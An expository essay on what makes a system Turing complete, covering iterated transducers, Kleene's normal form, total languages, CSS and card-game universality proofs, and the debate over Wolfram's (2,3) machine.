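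A finite-state transducer is a finite automaton that also writes. It reads one symbol at a time and may write a few symbols before reading the next. Right moves are easy for it, but left moves are harder. In 1B0, the new state letter has to go in front of the 1, but the transducer would normally have copied the 1 before reading the B. It therefore holds back one symbol, writing each symbol only after reading the one that follows. Here is the step from 1B0 to A11, with # marking the end of the string.

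| Symbol read | Symbols written | What the transducer remembers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
| B | none | 1 and B |
| 0 | A11 | that it has made the change |
| # | # | nothing |

When it reads the 0, it can select the entry that applies. It writes the new state letter A, then the 1 it was holding back, then the 1 that replaces the 0. If there were more symbols before the end, it would copy them.

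For this table the transducer needs eleven states. In three of them it has not yet read the state letter and is holding back a 0, a 1 or nothing. Six more combine each of those three possibilities with the letter A or B. The tenth is for having just moved right, when the transducer must add a blank if the string ends there, and the eleventh is for copying the rest of the string. By the same count, a table with *n* states and *m* symbols needs a transducer with (*n* + 1)(*m* + 1) + 2 states.

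Burjons, Frei and Raszyk use essentially this construction in *From Finite-Valued Nondeterministic Transducers to Deterministic Two-Tape Automata* (2020). They put the state in the same cell as the scanned symbol, and their transducer reads one cell ahead and keeps the three most recent cells in a buffer.

We reproduce the whole run by starting with A0 and feeding each output back as the next input. The passes produce 1B0, A11, B011, A0111, 1B111 and finally 11H11, where H means that whoever is running the loop should stop. This works for any table and any number of steps, because each pass computes the step function and so turns a correct configuration into the correct next one.

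For the universal machine with four states and six symbols, the formula gives 37 states. So a transducer with 37 states can carry out any computation if something keeps feeding its output back. In a single pass, it can't check whether a row of a's is followed by the same number of b's. The loop does no calculation, since it only returns the string and looks for an H.

The construction also works without a state letter that moves through the string. *Regular Model Checking with Regular Relations* (2019) applies the same idea to two-counter machines, which have only a numbered list of instructions and two counters. The configuration begins with a row of 0s that gives the number of the current instruction. The transducer reads this row, branches to its part for that instruction, and applies the instruction to the rest of the string. Even for these machines, no method can decide in every case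 whether repeated passes will ever reach the halt instruction.

### How much the number of passes matters

If we fix the number of passes in advance, a larger automaton can do all of them in one. Suppose two copies of the eleven-state transducer run in a row, with the second reading each symbol as soon as the first writes it. There are 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of states, so the two copies amount to one transducer with 121 states. Six copies amount to one with 11⁶ = 1,771,561 states, which is enough to take the two-state machine from start to halt in one pass. Most of those states would never come up, but their number is finite, so the combined machine is still a finite transducer. *On some Open Problems for Finite Automata with Translucent Input Letters* (2026) notes that transducers that make a constant number of sweeps over their input can recognise only what an ordinary finite automaton can.

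Transducers can do more when the number of passes can grow with the input. In *Iterated uniform finite-state transducers on unary languages* (2023), Kutrib, Malcher and colleagues study transducers that apply the same rules in every pass and never change the length of the string. One example checks whether the number of marks in a row is a multiple of eight. In each of three passes, the transducer keeps one of every two remaining marks, crosses off the other and checks that none is left over. It needs two states, whereas an automaton that reads the row once needs eight. If the passes can continue for as long as there are marks to halve, the same method can tell whether the number of marks is a power of two, which no finite automaton can do. A row of 1,024 marks takes about ten passes. Kutrib and colleagues report that a number of passes proportional to the logarithm of the input's length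 is enough to go beyond finite automata.

Gao, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *A Computation Model with Automatic Functions and Relations as Primitive Operations*, found a similar pattern with slightly different steps. Their machines have a fixed number of registers, each holding a string. In one step they can apply any function whose results a finite automaton can check by reading the input and output side by side. They can add in one step, but multiplication takes repeated steps. With a constant number of steps, these machines recognise only what finite automata can. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, they solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve in polynomial time.

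The string must also be able to grow, because if every pass preserves its length, the computation never has more room than it started with. Gao and colleagues showed that length-preserving sweeps can still recognise all the context-sensitive languages if the transducer may choose between several moves. These languages are the sets of strings that a Turing machine with such choices can recognise using tape proportional to the length of the input. That is much more than a finite automaton can recognise, but much less than a Turing machine with unlimited tape can.

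In *Iterated sequential transducers as language generating devices*, Bordihn, Fernau and colleagues (2006) studied how transducers can generate sets of strings by repeated passes. According to Kutrib and colleagues, when such transducers can change the string's length and choose between moves, three states are enough to generate sets whose membership no Turing machine can decide. In the two-state example, each pass lengthens the string by at most one symbol. This much growth is also enough for a universal machine, since a Turing machine visits at most one new square per step.

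### One search outside everything else

Kleene had found a similar division of labour in the theory of functions. In its modern form, his normal form theorem states that for every computable function *f* there is a number *e* such that

*f*(*x*) = *U*(μ*y* *T*(*e*, *x*, *y*)).

The symbol μ*y* means "the least *y* such that". For Turing machines, we can take *T*(*e*, *x*, *y*) to mean that *y* is the code number of a complete record of machine *e* running on input *x* until it halts. *U* extracts the answer from the end of that record. ProofWiki's *Kleene's Normal Form Theorem* also covers functions that have no value for some inputs, and for those inputs both sides of the equation are undefined. The same *T* and *U* work for every function, with only *e* changing.

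In the two-state example, the record is

A0,1B0,A11,B011,A0111,1B111,11H11

and we can turn any such string into a number by listing all possible strings in order of length. To check *T*, we confirm that the record starts correctly, that each configuration follows from the previous one by the table, and that the last one contains an H. *U* then counts the 1s in the last configuration and gives four. Both jobs always finish, because the record is already complete and we only have to go through it. In fact, *T* and *U* are primitive recursive, which means that every loop in them can have a limit that we work out before it starts.

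The only uncertainty is whether the search for *y* will end. We try 0, then 1, then 2, until some number passes the test. If the machine never halts, no number passes and the search goes on forever. Kleene's *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (1943) describes such a search as following the same procedure whether or not a suitable number exists, but with "the matter of its termination in doubt".

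This method would be hopeless in practice. The record above is 33 characters long and uses six different characters, so the search would first have to try more than nine million billion billion shorter strings. Repeating the one-pass rewriting finds the same record in six passes. But the theorem shows that no computation, however complicated, needs more than one unbounded search.

Even a function that has a value for every input may require this search. Ackermann's function is an example because it is not primitive recursive. If a primitive recursive function bounded the search for *y*, we could replace the search with a loop that has a fixed limit, and Ackermann's function would be primitive recursive.

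Programmers have a similar result about loops. Old Dominion University's *Turing Completeness* (2022) describes a theorem that Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini published in 1966. Any program, however tangled its jumps, has an equivalent that only does things in sequence, chooses between two blocks of code, and repeats a block until some condition holds. One loop of this last kind is enough. We number the program's instructions, keep the number of the current one in a variable, and repeatedly carry out whichever instruction it indicates. For Post's worker, who added one to a number by following four directions, the program looks like this:

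```
direction := 1
while direction is not 4:
    if direction is 1:
        move right
        direction := 2
    else if direction is 2:
        if the box has a mark: direction := 1
        otherwise: direction := 3
    else if direction is 3:
        mark the box
        direction := 4
```

In Post's version, the worker alternates between directions 1 and 2 until he reaches an empty box. The program here doesn't need that inner loop, because it returns to direction 1 by changing a variable and going round the outer loop again. Everything inside the outer loop finishes quickly, so only the "while" line can make the program run forever.

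Removing this kind of loop can therefore make a language lose its universality, unless recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, replaces it. Course notes from Old Dominion University give the example of PostScript, a Turing-complete language for telling printers what to draw. A badly written PostScript document can make a printer run for ever. Adobe's later format, PDF, keeps many of the same drawing operators but has no unbounded loop and no named procedures that could call themselves. The notes suggest, partly as speculation, that Adobe gave up universality to make printing times predictable.

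### Leaving the loop to the environment

In "total" programming languages, every program terminates. Programmers who like these languages often concede that they are not Turing complete. The computer scientist Conor McBride (2015), in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, calls this concession a "false confession".

McBride's method is to write a program that describes a computation without running it to the end. Instead of calling itself, the program returns a request for the call, together with instructions for what to do with the reply. Describing a Turing machine this way requires only a test for whether a configuration has halted and a step function that computes the next configuration. If the configuration has halted, the program returns it as the answer. Otherwise it returns a request to continue from the next configuration. Both the test and the step always finish, so the language accepts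 the program even if the machine it describes never halts.

McBride's simplest way to answer the requests is an engine that has a supply of petrol and uses one unit for each request. With six units, the engine runs the two-state machine until it halts and returns the final configuration. With five, it runs out and returns "no", which means only that five units were not enough. The engine always stops, so it too can be a program in the total language. Adding petrol never changes an answer that a smaller amount would have produced, but there is no general rule for calculating how much a given machine needs. If there were, we could decide whether any machine halts by giving it that much petrol and seeing whether it finished.

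McBride also suggests leaving the amount of petrol blank. In Agda, the total language he uses, the user can then add one unit at a time and resume the evaluation for as long as they are willing to wait. He admits that this is a clunkier way to consent to a program's continuing than keeping the electricity on. The Idris module *Data.Recursion.Free*, partly based on his paper, can run such computations for a while or, given a proof that they terminate, to completion.

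McBride anticipates the objection that the language is not Turing complete because the surrounding system does the unbounded running. He thinks this has merit only as a warning against classifying a language without saying how its programs are to run. That seems right, but it supports the objection as much as it supports McBride. A total language evaluated in the ordinary way does compute less. McBride points out that some programs always terminate but cannot be proved to terminate within the language, including the language's own evaluator. The Turing-complete system is the language together with an environment that keeps granting its requests.

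### What the loop has to supply

An external loop has to repeat the step without a fixed limit, detect when to stop, and have enough storage to carry everything from one pass to the next. The stopping test can be very simple. In the string version, a finite automaton can check the string for an H, or the transducer can signal that it has written one.

Repetition can be built into a system instead of coming from a separate program or a person pressing a key. A University of Washington teaching slide lists unlimited repetition of the step, whether explicit or implicit (as in cellular automata), as one of the requirements for Turing completeness. In the Game of Life, the rules apply again at every tick, and nobody normally describes the ticks as outside the game. The definition of a Turing machine also includes repetition, since a run is a sequence of steps. So whether a loop is "external" depends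 partly on what we count as the system.

Storage is the requirement people most easily overlook. Suppose a system has *n* internal states, and the loop carries only *b* bits from one pass to the next. Each pass can begin in at most *n* · 2*ᵇ* conditions. With ten states and three bits, the limit is 80. If the system hasn't stopped after 80 passes, the next one must begin in a condition that has already come up. The same condition always leads to the same result, so the run then repeats for ever.

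A larger finite system can take longer to stop or repeat a condition. One with 1,000 states and 100 bits of feedback has more than 10³³ conditions, and could run for longer than anyone could wait. In principle, we could still decide whether it halts by recording each condition until the system stopped or repeated one. Burjons and colleagues use this procedure in a proof about Turing machines. It works for any machine that reaches only finitely many configurations, but they show that no algorithm can decide in every case which machines those are. So no general method can tell us in advance whether a loop will need unlimited storage.

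The argument depends on the assumptions that no new input arrives between passes and that *b* counts everything the loop preserves. The second assumption can be misleading when the program uses a tape. A program driving a two-symbol tape may return only one bit to the control at each step, but it also keeps the rest of the tape, which has no size limit, so the bound doesn't apply. The control can receive very little information at each step as long as the amount stored outside it can keep growing.

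The storage doesn't have to be erasable. Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, describes how a growing history can imitate a tape. Every time the machine writes a symbol, it adds an entry that gives the symbol, the square's number and the time. To read a square, it looks for the most recent entry with that number. A person with a pen and no rubber could work like this, although looking things up would take longer as the history grew.

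The storage can also be supplied all at once. Esparza and Krasotin show that passes which never lengthen the string can still simulate a Turing machine if the input is followed by enough blanks. Any run that halts uses only a finite number of squares, so some finite strip is long enough. But no general rule gives that length beforehand, for the same reason that none gives the amount of McBride's petrol. Someone who cuts the strip in advance must therefore start again with a longer one whenever it turns out to be too short.

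### When every pass finishes

A system can be Turing complete even if every pass through it is guaranteed to finish. People sometimes object that the halting problem is easy for such a system, since the answer is always yes, but unsolvable for a Turing complete one. The same argument would rule out Turing machines, whose individual steps always finish. It would also rule out every computer, even one with unlimited memory, because its processor is designed to finish each instruction.

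The halting problem is about whether repeated passes will ever produce a halt marker, not whether one pass will end. Kleene's work shows how these questions differ. We can always check whether *T*(*a*, *a*, *y*) holds for particular numbers, meaning that *y* codes a halting record of machine *a* running on its own code number. But no method can decide, for every *a*, whether such a *y* exists.

Suppose a method did exist. We could then build a machine D that takes a number *a* and halts if there is no such *y*, but runs for ever if there is one. D has its own code number, *d*. If D halts on *d*, then a halting record of that run exists, so by design D should have run for ever. If D doesn't halt on *d*, no such record exists, so it should have halted. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such method, even though checking any single record is straightforward.

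The same thing happens with strings. A finite automaton can check whether one configuration of a regular transition system follows from another in a single step. But Esparza and Krasotin explain that Turing machines are so easy to encode in these systems that all the interesting questions about the systems' long-term behaviour are undecidable.

The objection has some force against the claim that the pass alone is Turing complete. If nobody repeats the pass, the 37-state transducer reads its string, writes one more configuration and stops.

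### Only suitable tables work

In an online discussion about whether language models are Turing complete, the commenter vidarh argued that any function from three bits to five bits becomes a Turing complete system if we add a loop and input and output around it. As an example, vidarh gave Wolfram's machine with two states and three symbols, and said its table takes 30 bits.

The size given for the table is slightly too large because it allows five bits per entry, and four are enough. Two states and three symbols make six entries, and looking one up takes three bits of input, one for the state and two for the symbol. Each entry specifies one of three symbols to write, one of two directions and one of two next states. That makes twelve possibilities, which fit in four bits, so the whole table fits in 24. The fifth bit comes from allowing three bits for the symbol when two are enough. There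 are only 12⁶ = 2,985,984 tables of this size, so if we numbered them all, 22 bits would identify any one of them.

The more serious mistake is the word "any". A function that outputs "write a blank, move right and go to state A" for every input also maps three bits to five, as Wolfram's table does. In a loop with an endless tape, it would erase one square after another for ever, whatever was on the tape at the start.

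Many less obvious tables fail too. In one of every 32 possible tables, all six entries move in the same direction, so the machine never reads what it has written and can do no more than a finite automaton.

Some more sophisticated systems have unlimited storage and unlimited repetition but still can't compute everything a Turing machine can. A pushdown system keeps its data in a stack and can reach only the top item. The stack can grow forever, but Esparza and Krasotin report that a finite automaton can check in one pass whether one configuration leads to another, however many steps that takes.

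Garrison makes a claim similar to vidarh's, that any system that can maintain its state and reliably consult its own history is Turing complete. In the proof, however, the system also works out a universal machine's next move at every step. A perfect memory would not help a system that could only apply the erasing rule.

Vidarh's example does support a claim about systems that can carry out any table we choose. If a system can reliably look up six entries of our choosing, we can give it the table of a suitable machine, and a loop with a tape can handle the rest of the computation. This requires very little of the system, but someone has to choose the table.

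## How much the operator and the encoding may contribute

Almost anything can look Turing complete if the operator is able to compute. Dalaklis and Fields (2026), in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, give an example from Riftbound, a trading card game. A player could decide to simulate a certain Turing machine on a certain input and concede if the machine halts. No general method can predict whether such players will concede, but this doesn't depend on the cards, since a player could do the same at noughts and crosses.

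Some operators help a system by repeating a fixed act, such as pressing the same two keys, whatever the system shows. Others choose between moves that the rules leave open. Still others compute, meaning they look at the system's state, work out what should come next and put it there. A person with a pencil and a card of rules is computing in this sense, however easy each step may be. Some of the work may also be done in the encoding, because somebody has to prepare the starting state and interpret the result.

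### A web page that needs a user

CSS is the language that tells a web browser how to display a page. It consists of rules such as "if this box is ticked, make the next one orange", and it traditionally has no loops. In 2011 a programmer, Eli Fox-Epstein, used it to run Rule 110, a cellular automaton on a single row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right holds 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours hold 1. All other cells stay as they are. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

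```
0001000
0011000
0111000
1101000
```

Fox-Epstein's page relied on its user to run Rule 110, though the page might seem Turing complete because the mathematician Matthew Cook had already proved that Rule 110 is. The cells were checkboxes, with a new row for each step. The CSS rules could pick out the next box to tick, but they could not tick it. In one version the user clicked on the box, and in a larger version the user just pressed the tab key and the space bar in turn. Those two keys were enough because the tab key skips any box that the rules have hidden.

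After bgruber (2011) posted the page to the forum Hacker News in *HTML + CSS3 is Turing complete*, some readers objected that the user was still providing the loop. Fox-Epstein replied that pressing two keys was "just as legitimate as requiring that you plug a computer into a wall". Other readers pointed out that the page had a fixed number of cells, and that a wider grid needed more code. One of them compared this with the programming language C, in which a hundred lines can use a huge amount of memory, so it is reasonable to ignore the memory limit. Ignoring it would be much less reasonable if every bit of memory required its own line of code.

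Fox-Epstein later accepted this second criticism. Eli and Jonas explain in *CSS3 proven to be turing complete* that the original rules found a cell in the next row by counting along the page one element at a time, so wider rows needed longer rules. This method can decide only problems that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial space, meaning that the tape the machine needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Turing machines in general have no such limit.

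The revised page finds the next cell differently and needs only a fixed set of rules. Eli and Jonas assume that the page grows after every step, and that somebody then applies "a finite, predetermined sequence of mouse and key events". They compare the growing page to a film screening where the projectionist changes reels without a break. The operator now has to supply more page as well as press keys.

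Clement Cherlin's project *CSS is Turing Complete* almost eliminates key presses. The user moves the mouse pointer to a marked spot during the first five seconds and leaves it there. In Cherlin's first program, an adder, each bit is a box that swings from side to side. A 0 swings left when a 1 swings right, so delaying a box by half a cycle turns one into the other. The rules delay a box by sliding it under the resting pointer at the right moment. An area that keeps changing size makes the browser repeatedly check what is under the pointer. A later program switches bits more reliably and runs a two-state busy beaver machine like the one described earlier.

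Cherlin dismisses previous proofs because they needed human involvement, and says that by that standard a pencil and paper, or a desert full of rocks, would also be Turing complete. This is unfair to the version in which a person presses two keys, tab and space. That person doesn't need to look at the screen, whereas anyone who computes with rocks has to look at them and apply a rule to decide which one to move.

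Cherlin also says that the new result's only caveat is the capacity of the user's browser. But no machine with two states and two symbols is universal. More states should be easy to add, but the tape is a bigger problem. The computer scientist David Eppstein, who posts as 11011110 (2026), notes that the tape cells appear to be elements of the page, so the tape's size is fixed in advance. The page can therefore carry out any computation if we already know how much tape it needs, but as with any tape of fixed length, we can always decide whether a run will halt.

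In February 2026, Lyra Rebane published a CSS version of the 8086, an early processor from the family that most personal computers still use. Rebane explains in *x86CSS* that it runs ordinary compiled programs and has its own clock, made from a CSS animation, so the user doesn't have to do anything. By default it has 1,536 bytes of memory. Anyone can increase this before building the page, but not while it is running, so it is a finite automaton. Even the default memory has about 10³⁶⁹⁹ possible states, too many for anyone to analyse the machine by listing them. Eli and Jonas, by contrast, need an operator but assume unlimited storage.

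### Clocks and key presses

Fox-Epstein's comparison with a wall socket is a good one for repetition. A processor does nothing without a clock, a circuit that sends it the same pulse billions of times a second, but nobody thinks the clock does the computing. Someone who presses two keys in turn isn't doing the computing either. One Hacker News reader asked whether two drinking-bird toys tapping the keys would count, and they would do the job as well as a person. Clicking on a highlighted box is slightly different, since the user has to look at the page and act on what it shows.

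*Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of systems that nobody designed to be programmable, lists such cases separately. Besides CSS, they include PowerPoint slides on which the user always clicks the only active button. According to the catalogue, the user adds no computing power, but these examples are less satisfying than systems that run by themselves.

An operator who only repeats a fixed act can still contribute by choosing when to stop. Suppose a page only adds one to a counter at each key press. Someone who already knows the answer to a problem can make the page display it by stopping at the right moment. The signal to stop must therefore come from the system, as the letter H did when a transducer rewrote one configuration after another.

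### Games with and without choices

An operator who makes choices can contribute much more. When one of Turing's choice machines reaches a point that its table leaves open, it waits for an external operator to decide. Such a machine could have a single state, in which it writes either 0 or 1 as the operator chooses, moves right and repeats. If the operator made the right choices, it would write out δ, the sequence that Turing proved no machine can compute.

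Turing introduced choice machines with axiomatic systems in mind, because several rules of inference may apply at the same point in a proof. These choices are not a problem if we only want to know which formulas are provable, because, as Turing explained, an ordinary machine can number the possible sequences of choices and try them one by one. But if a single run is supposed to produce a definite answer, the operator's choices must not affect that answer.

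The best-known way to ensure this is to leave the operator no choices. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) did this in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, for a card game in which two players cast spells and summon creatures. They built a universal Turing machine with two states and eighteen symbols out of tournament-legal cards.

The tape consists of creature tokens. A token's type is the symbol on that square, so an Aetherborn is the first symbol and a Sliver the eighteenth. Its strength shows its distance from the scanned square, starting at 2 on the scanned square itself and rising by 1 with each square. Tokens to the left are green and tokens to the right are white. Each of the 36 entries in the machine's table is another creature, whose text the players have edited using other cards. One of these creatures, for example, creates a white Sliver of strength 2 whenever an Aetherborn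 dies. Only the eighteen creatures for the current state are active at any time.

A step of the machine takes several turns:

1. Alice casts a spell that weakens every creature by 2, which kills only the token on the scanned square.
2. One of the eighteen active creatures reacts to this death by creating a new token, whose type is the symbol to write and whose colour gives the direction to move.
3. Alice's later spells strengthen the tokens on one side and weaken those on the other, so that the tape shifts by one square.

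Alice never has a choice. She begins each turn with one card in her hand, and another card, Wild Evocation, forces her to cast it. She can't use her only land, and neither player can attack. If the machine reaches its halting entry, she wins. If it runs for ever, the game is a draw under the rules for loops that the players can't break. The tape also grows by itself. Special tokens mark its two ends, and when one of them dies, other cards create a blank square and a new marker one place further out.

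An earlier four-player version by Churchill did not achieve this. Some of its cards had effects that a player "may" use, and a player who declined would stop the computation or change its course. The 2019 version uses only compulsory effects.

The players still do a good deal of work. They have to notice which creature has died, find the one that reacts and put the right token into play, much as a person at a desk applies a table of rules. But every instruction they follow is on a card or in the rulebook, including the instruction to carry on. The rules of Magic require players to do what Wild Evocation says, whereas nothing in CSS requires anyone to press the tab key.

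Churchill and colleagues also had to limit how players name numbers. Some cards require a player to choose a number, and by convention players may describe it in any way that both accept. In some positions, whoever names the larger number wins at once, but no general method can compare numbers described in arbitrary ways. A single move could then have a result that no machine can work out, so the proof requires players to use ordinary binary notation.

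*Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) puts choices back into the game. Over several rounds the players choose numbers, which go on the tape, and the machine then searches for a value of *x* that solves an equation containing them. Deciding who can force a win is now at least as hard as deciding which statements of arithmetic are true, which is far harder than the halting problem. The extra difficulty comes from having to consider every choice the players might make. Once they have chosen their numbers, an ordinary Turing machine can reproduce the rest of the game, so the cards compute no more than before.

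Riftbound players contribute much more than Magic players, though the two games look similar. Dalaklis and Fields use three cards to record the machine's state in binary and a row of tokens, each in one of four conditions, as the tape. The number of tokens of another type gives the position of the scanned square. No card contains the machine's table, so the player looks up the right entry, compares the old state and symbol with the new ones, and plays whatever cards will make the changes. The opponent could also interfere at any time, which is why Dalaklis and Fields call their result weaker than the one for Magic.

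The paper considers only strategies in which each move depends solely on the state of the game. This rules out a player who ignores the board, runs a Turing machine in private and concedes if it halts. But it doesn't limit how much work the player may do to choose a move. A player who found a machine's description spelled out in tokens on the board, worked out whether it halts and then conceded would be following a permitted strategy. The strategy in the proof doesn't use this freedom, since it needs only simple comparisons, but a Turing machine's control does exactly those comparisons.

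### Davis's definition

In the 1950s John McCarthy and Claude Shannon asked for a definition of a universal machine that would settle, among other things, how simple the encoding has to be. Calvert, Harizanov and colleagues, in *In Memory of Martin Davis*, describe the answer that the logician Martin Davis gave in 1956. It uses the idea of a computably enumerable set, which is a set whose members some machine can list one by one, perhaps without ever finishing. A machine *M* is universal, according to Davis, if for every computably enumerable set *W* there is a computable function *f* such that

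*x* belongs to *W* if and only if *M* eventually halts when it starts from the configuration *f*(*x*).

The encoding *f* may be complicated, but it must always finish, which limits what it can contribute. Suppose *M* were universal but so simple that we could always tell whether it will halt. We could then decide whether *x* belongs to *W* by computing *f*(*x*) and checking whether *M* halts from there. This would work for every computably enumerable set *W*, including the set of machines that halt on their own code numbers, which no method can decide. So no *M* this simple is universal, whatever the encoding.

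The definition needs no rule for reading the output, because it depends only on whether *M* halts. Davis nevertheless proved that every machine that meets the definition can simulate all Turing machines. Other logicians proposed alternatives, and Nozaki's *On the Notion of Universality of Turing Machine* (1969) compared several. Some simple machines turned out not to be universal under the definition Nozaki recommended.

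### Rule 110 and its background

Davis's definition doesn't fit cellular automata very well. They have no halting state and usually no blank cells, so the starting row is infinite. *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (2025) points out that we have to restrict what this row may contain, because otherwise we could write every possible output into it, and an automaton that never changes any cell would count as universal.

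Cook's proof for Rule 110 places the input between two different patterns, one repeating endlessly to the left and the other to the right. Esolang's *W110* notes that nobody knows whether Rule 110 is Turing complete without this infinite background. The proof shows that Rule 110 can imitate cyclic tag systems, which rewrite strings by very simple rules, and that one of these can imitate a universal Turing machine. Cook specified how to write the input into the row. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) fills in the rest of the encoding, including how to read a configuration from the row and how long to wait for each simulated step.

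A repeating background contributes fairly little, because a short stretch of it determines the rest. Researchers call a system weakly universal if it needs such a background. *A weakly universal cellular automaton in the pentagrid with five states* (2014), for example, allows infinite input only if it consists of a finite word with one repeated word on each side. But a weaker requirement on the starting row makes small machines much easier to find. Neary and Woods report that the weakly universal machines based on Rule 110 are significantly smaller than earlier ones that needed a repeating pattern on only one side. The background also matters for the revised CSS page, because Cook's proof applies only if the added checkboxes continue the patterns instead of being left blank.

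In *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2,5) Turing machine really universal?*, Hughes (2012) found a proof that had overlooked this. Cook and the physicist Stephen Wolfram had claimed that a machine with two states and five symbols is universal because it can run Rule 110 by sweeping back and forth over the tape. But they assumed that every cell outside the input was 0. Hughes rejected the workaround of putting a limited number of copies of the patterns on each side and starting again with more whenever they run out, arguing that repeatedly restarting the machine from outside destroys any claim that it is universal.

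Hughes then repaired the proof without restarts. Under Rule 110, a row that repeats every six cells will always do so, which means it behaves like a ring of six cells. Such a ring has only 64 possible states and must eventually repeat one, so a finite table describes everything the background will ever do. From this table he worked out a new repeating pattern for the machine's tape, ten symbols long in his example, that produces the right background as the machine sweeps further out.

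### Wolfram's smaller machine

In 2007 Wolfram's company offered a prize for settling whether an even smaller machine, with two states and three symbols, is universal. Alex Smith of the University of Birmingham won the prize by proving that it is. Smith described a series of systems, each of which simulates the previous one for a limited number of steps. The starting tape contains the input for one limited computation after another, each of which can run longer than the last. The machine works along the tape, so if a computation needs a thousand steps, the machine will eventually reach a section that allows that many. The tape is infinite and never settles into a repeating pattern, but a process that isn't universal can generate it.

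The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007), posted to a mailing list for logicians. He argued that an encoding which tells a machine how long to run is too powerful, because it would also let us "prove" that machines with limited resources are universal. His example was the linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape can be no longer than a fixed multiple of its input. Such machines are not universal, but a very simple program can add a string of marks to the input, and the automaton can then run for as many steps as there are marks. Smith had reasoned that the machine must be universal because the encoding and the machine are universal together and the encoding alone is not. Pratt compared this to arguing that if *x* + *y* is infinite and *y* is finite, then *x* must be infinite, and said that this reasoning works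 for numbers but not for machines.

Smith (2007) replied in the same discussion that Pratt's combination is not universal, because the number of marks to add would have to be known in advance. A universal machine can search for something even when no one knows whether it exists. Smith's example was a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an open problem.

Pratt answered that the program doesn't have to be given the amount of room the computation needs, because it can keep counting and run the automaton again with more room each time. Each run has limited space, but if the computation ever halts, some run will have enough. So two parts that are not universal can be universal together. Smith didn't dispute this, but said that Pratt was now giving the automaton an unlimited supply of tape, which the definition of a linear bounded automaton forbids.

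Pratt's example shows that Smith's general principle fails when something restarts the machine, but it doesn't directly refute Smith's proof, in which the machine runs only once, from a tape that is complete at the start. Pratt (2007), in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy*, accepted this description of the proof and said that a single run was less objectionable than restarting the machine by hand. A repeating background didn't worry him much, since a Turing machine with a few more states could write one for itself. He was more suspicious of Smith's non-repeating tape because it "starts to look like restarting", and he asked why a universal machine couldn't simply simulate the other machine once. Pratt also quotes the computer scientist Bob Hearn, who complained that preparing the tape and interpreting the result did much of the work that a Turing machine would normally do.

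In a longer message, Smith argued that the disagreement was about definitions. He listed increasingly generous definitions of universality, from one that allows only finite tapes to one that allows infinite tapes generated by any non-universal process. Rule 110 first counts as universal when repeating backgrounds are allowed, while the two-state, three-symbol machine needs a still more generous definition. Smith thought that any cut-off would be arbitrary, and admitted that defining universality in terms of non-universal processes is somewhat circular.

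Several definitions from this debate restrict how the tape is prepared but hardly restrict how the result is interpreted. In Smith's most generous one, a system is universal if some process that always halts can deduce from the system's history what any Turing machine does in any given number of steps. But such a process could ignore the history and run the Turing machine itself for that many steps, so the definition, taken literally, makes even a stone universal. Pratt (2007), in *Simplest universal Turing machine*, proposed a definition that admitted Smith's machine, then decided that the definition was flawed. It allowed any computable test to examine the machine's record so far. A machine that only moved right forever would count as universal, because the test could use the length of the record as a clock while it simulated some other machine on the same input.

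The prize rules let the judges choose the definition. *Smallest universal machine* (Pratt, 2007) quotes Davis, a committee member, as saying that as far as he knew no member had approved the proof and that Wolfram's organisation had made the decision. When the debate began, Davis (2007), in *The definition of universal Turing machine*, pointed to two papers he had written on the subject in the 1950s. Smith's proof does not meet his definition because it uses an infinite starting tape and a machine that never halts. Smith did show that a very small machine can drive any computation if somebody prepares the tape in a particular way.

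According to a comment that Aaronson reproduces in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, McCarthy thought in the 1950s that the smallest universal machine would reveal something about the nature of computation. He was disappointed, because the proofs and encodings became more elaborate as the machines became smaller.

### A waterfall that plays chess

Some philosophers have suggested that a waterfall could count as playing chess, since we can invent a scheme that matches its states with positions and moves. This resembles Putnam's argument about the rock, except that a chess program must respond to many different positions. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson asks what would happen if we tried to use the waterfall to choose our moves. We would need one program to translate each position into a state of the water, and another to translate the water's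 behavior into a move. If we could get the same moves just as quickly without the waterfall, the translation programs would be choosing the moves. So the claim that the waterfall plays chess has content only if those programs are too weak to play chess by themselves.

Davis's definition limits the encoding to computations that finish, and Aaronson adds a limit on how long they take. The time limit matters because chess is finite, so a program that always finishes could play it perfectly, given enough time. To compare running times in the usual way, we have to imagine chess on larger and larger boards and measure how quickly the work grows.

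Turing completeness depends on a fixed way of writing inputs and reading outputs. If the writing and reading can produce the answers without the waterfall, the answers are no evidence about what the waterfall computes. One could object that whether a waterfall computes something shouldn't depend on whether it is useful to us. That may be a good objection if the question is whether the water has a mind, but it is less relevant to Turing completeness.

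### Replacing the system

Aaronson's thought experiment suggests a similar test for operators. We keep the operator, the storage and the encoding, replace the system with something trivial, and check whether the combination is still universal. If it is, we learned nothing about the system from the original demonstration.

| Demonstration | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSS page with two keys | Plain checkboxes without the CSS rules | The user ticks every box in turn, which is not universal |
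| Magic | Blank cards instead of the 36 edited creatures | A token dies and nothing replaces it, which is not universal |
| Riftbound | An unlimited supply of coins instead of cards | The player applies the same table to the coins, which is universal |

Riftbound's cards provide storage, since the player can create as many tokens as the machine needs. But coins would work just as well, because the player already has the machine's table and applies it. Cherlin worried about this same case, in which a person can turn a desert full of rocks into a computer.

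A system can fail this test and still be universal. If someone with pencil, paper and a universal machine's table also uses a laptop with unlimited storage, we can replace the laptop with a brick and the person can still compute anything a Turing machine can. The laptop therefore fails the test, even though it is universal by itself. A system can also pass without being universal by itself. In Pratt's example, the counting program and the linear bounded automaton both pass, because neither is universal without the other. A computer's power supply passes too. The test shows whether a part is necessary, but we still have to work out what the part does.

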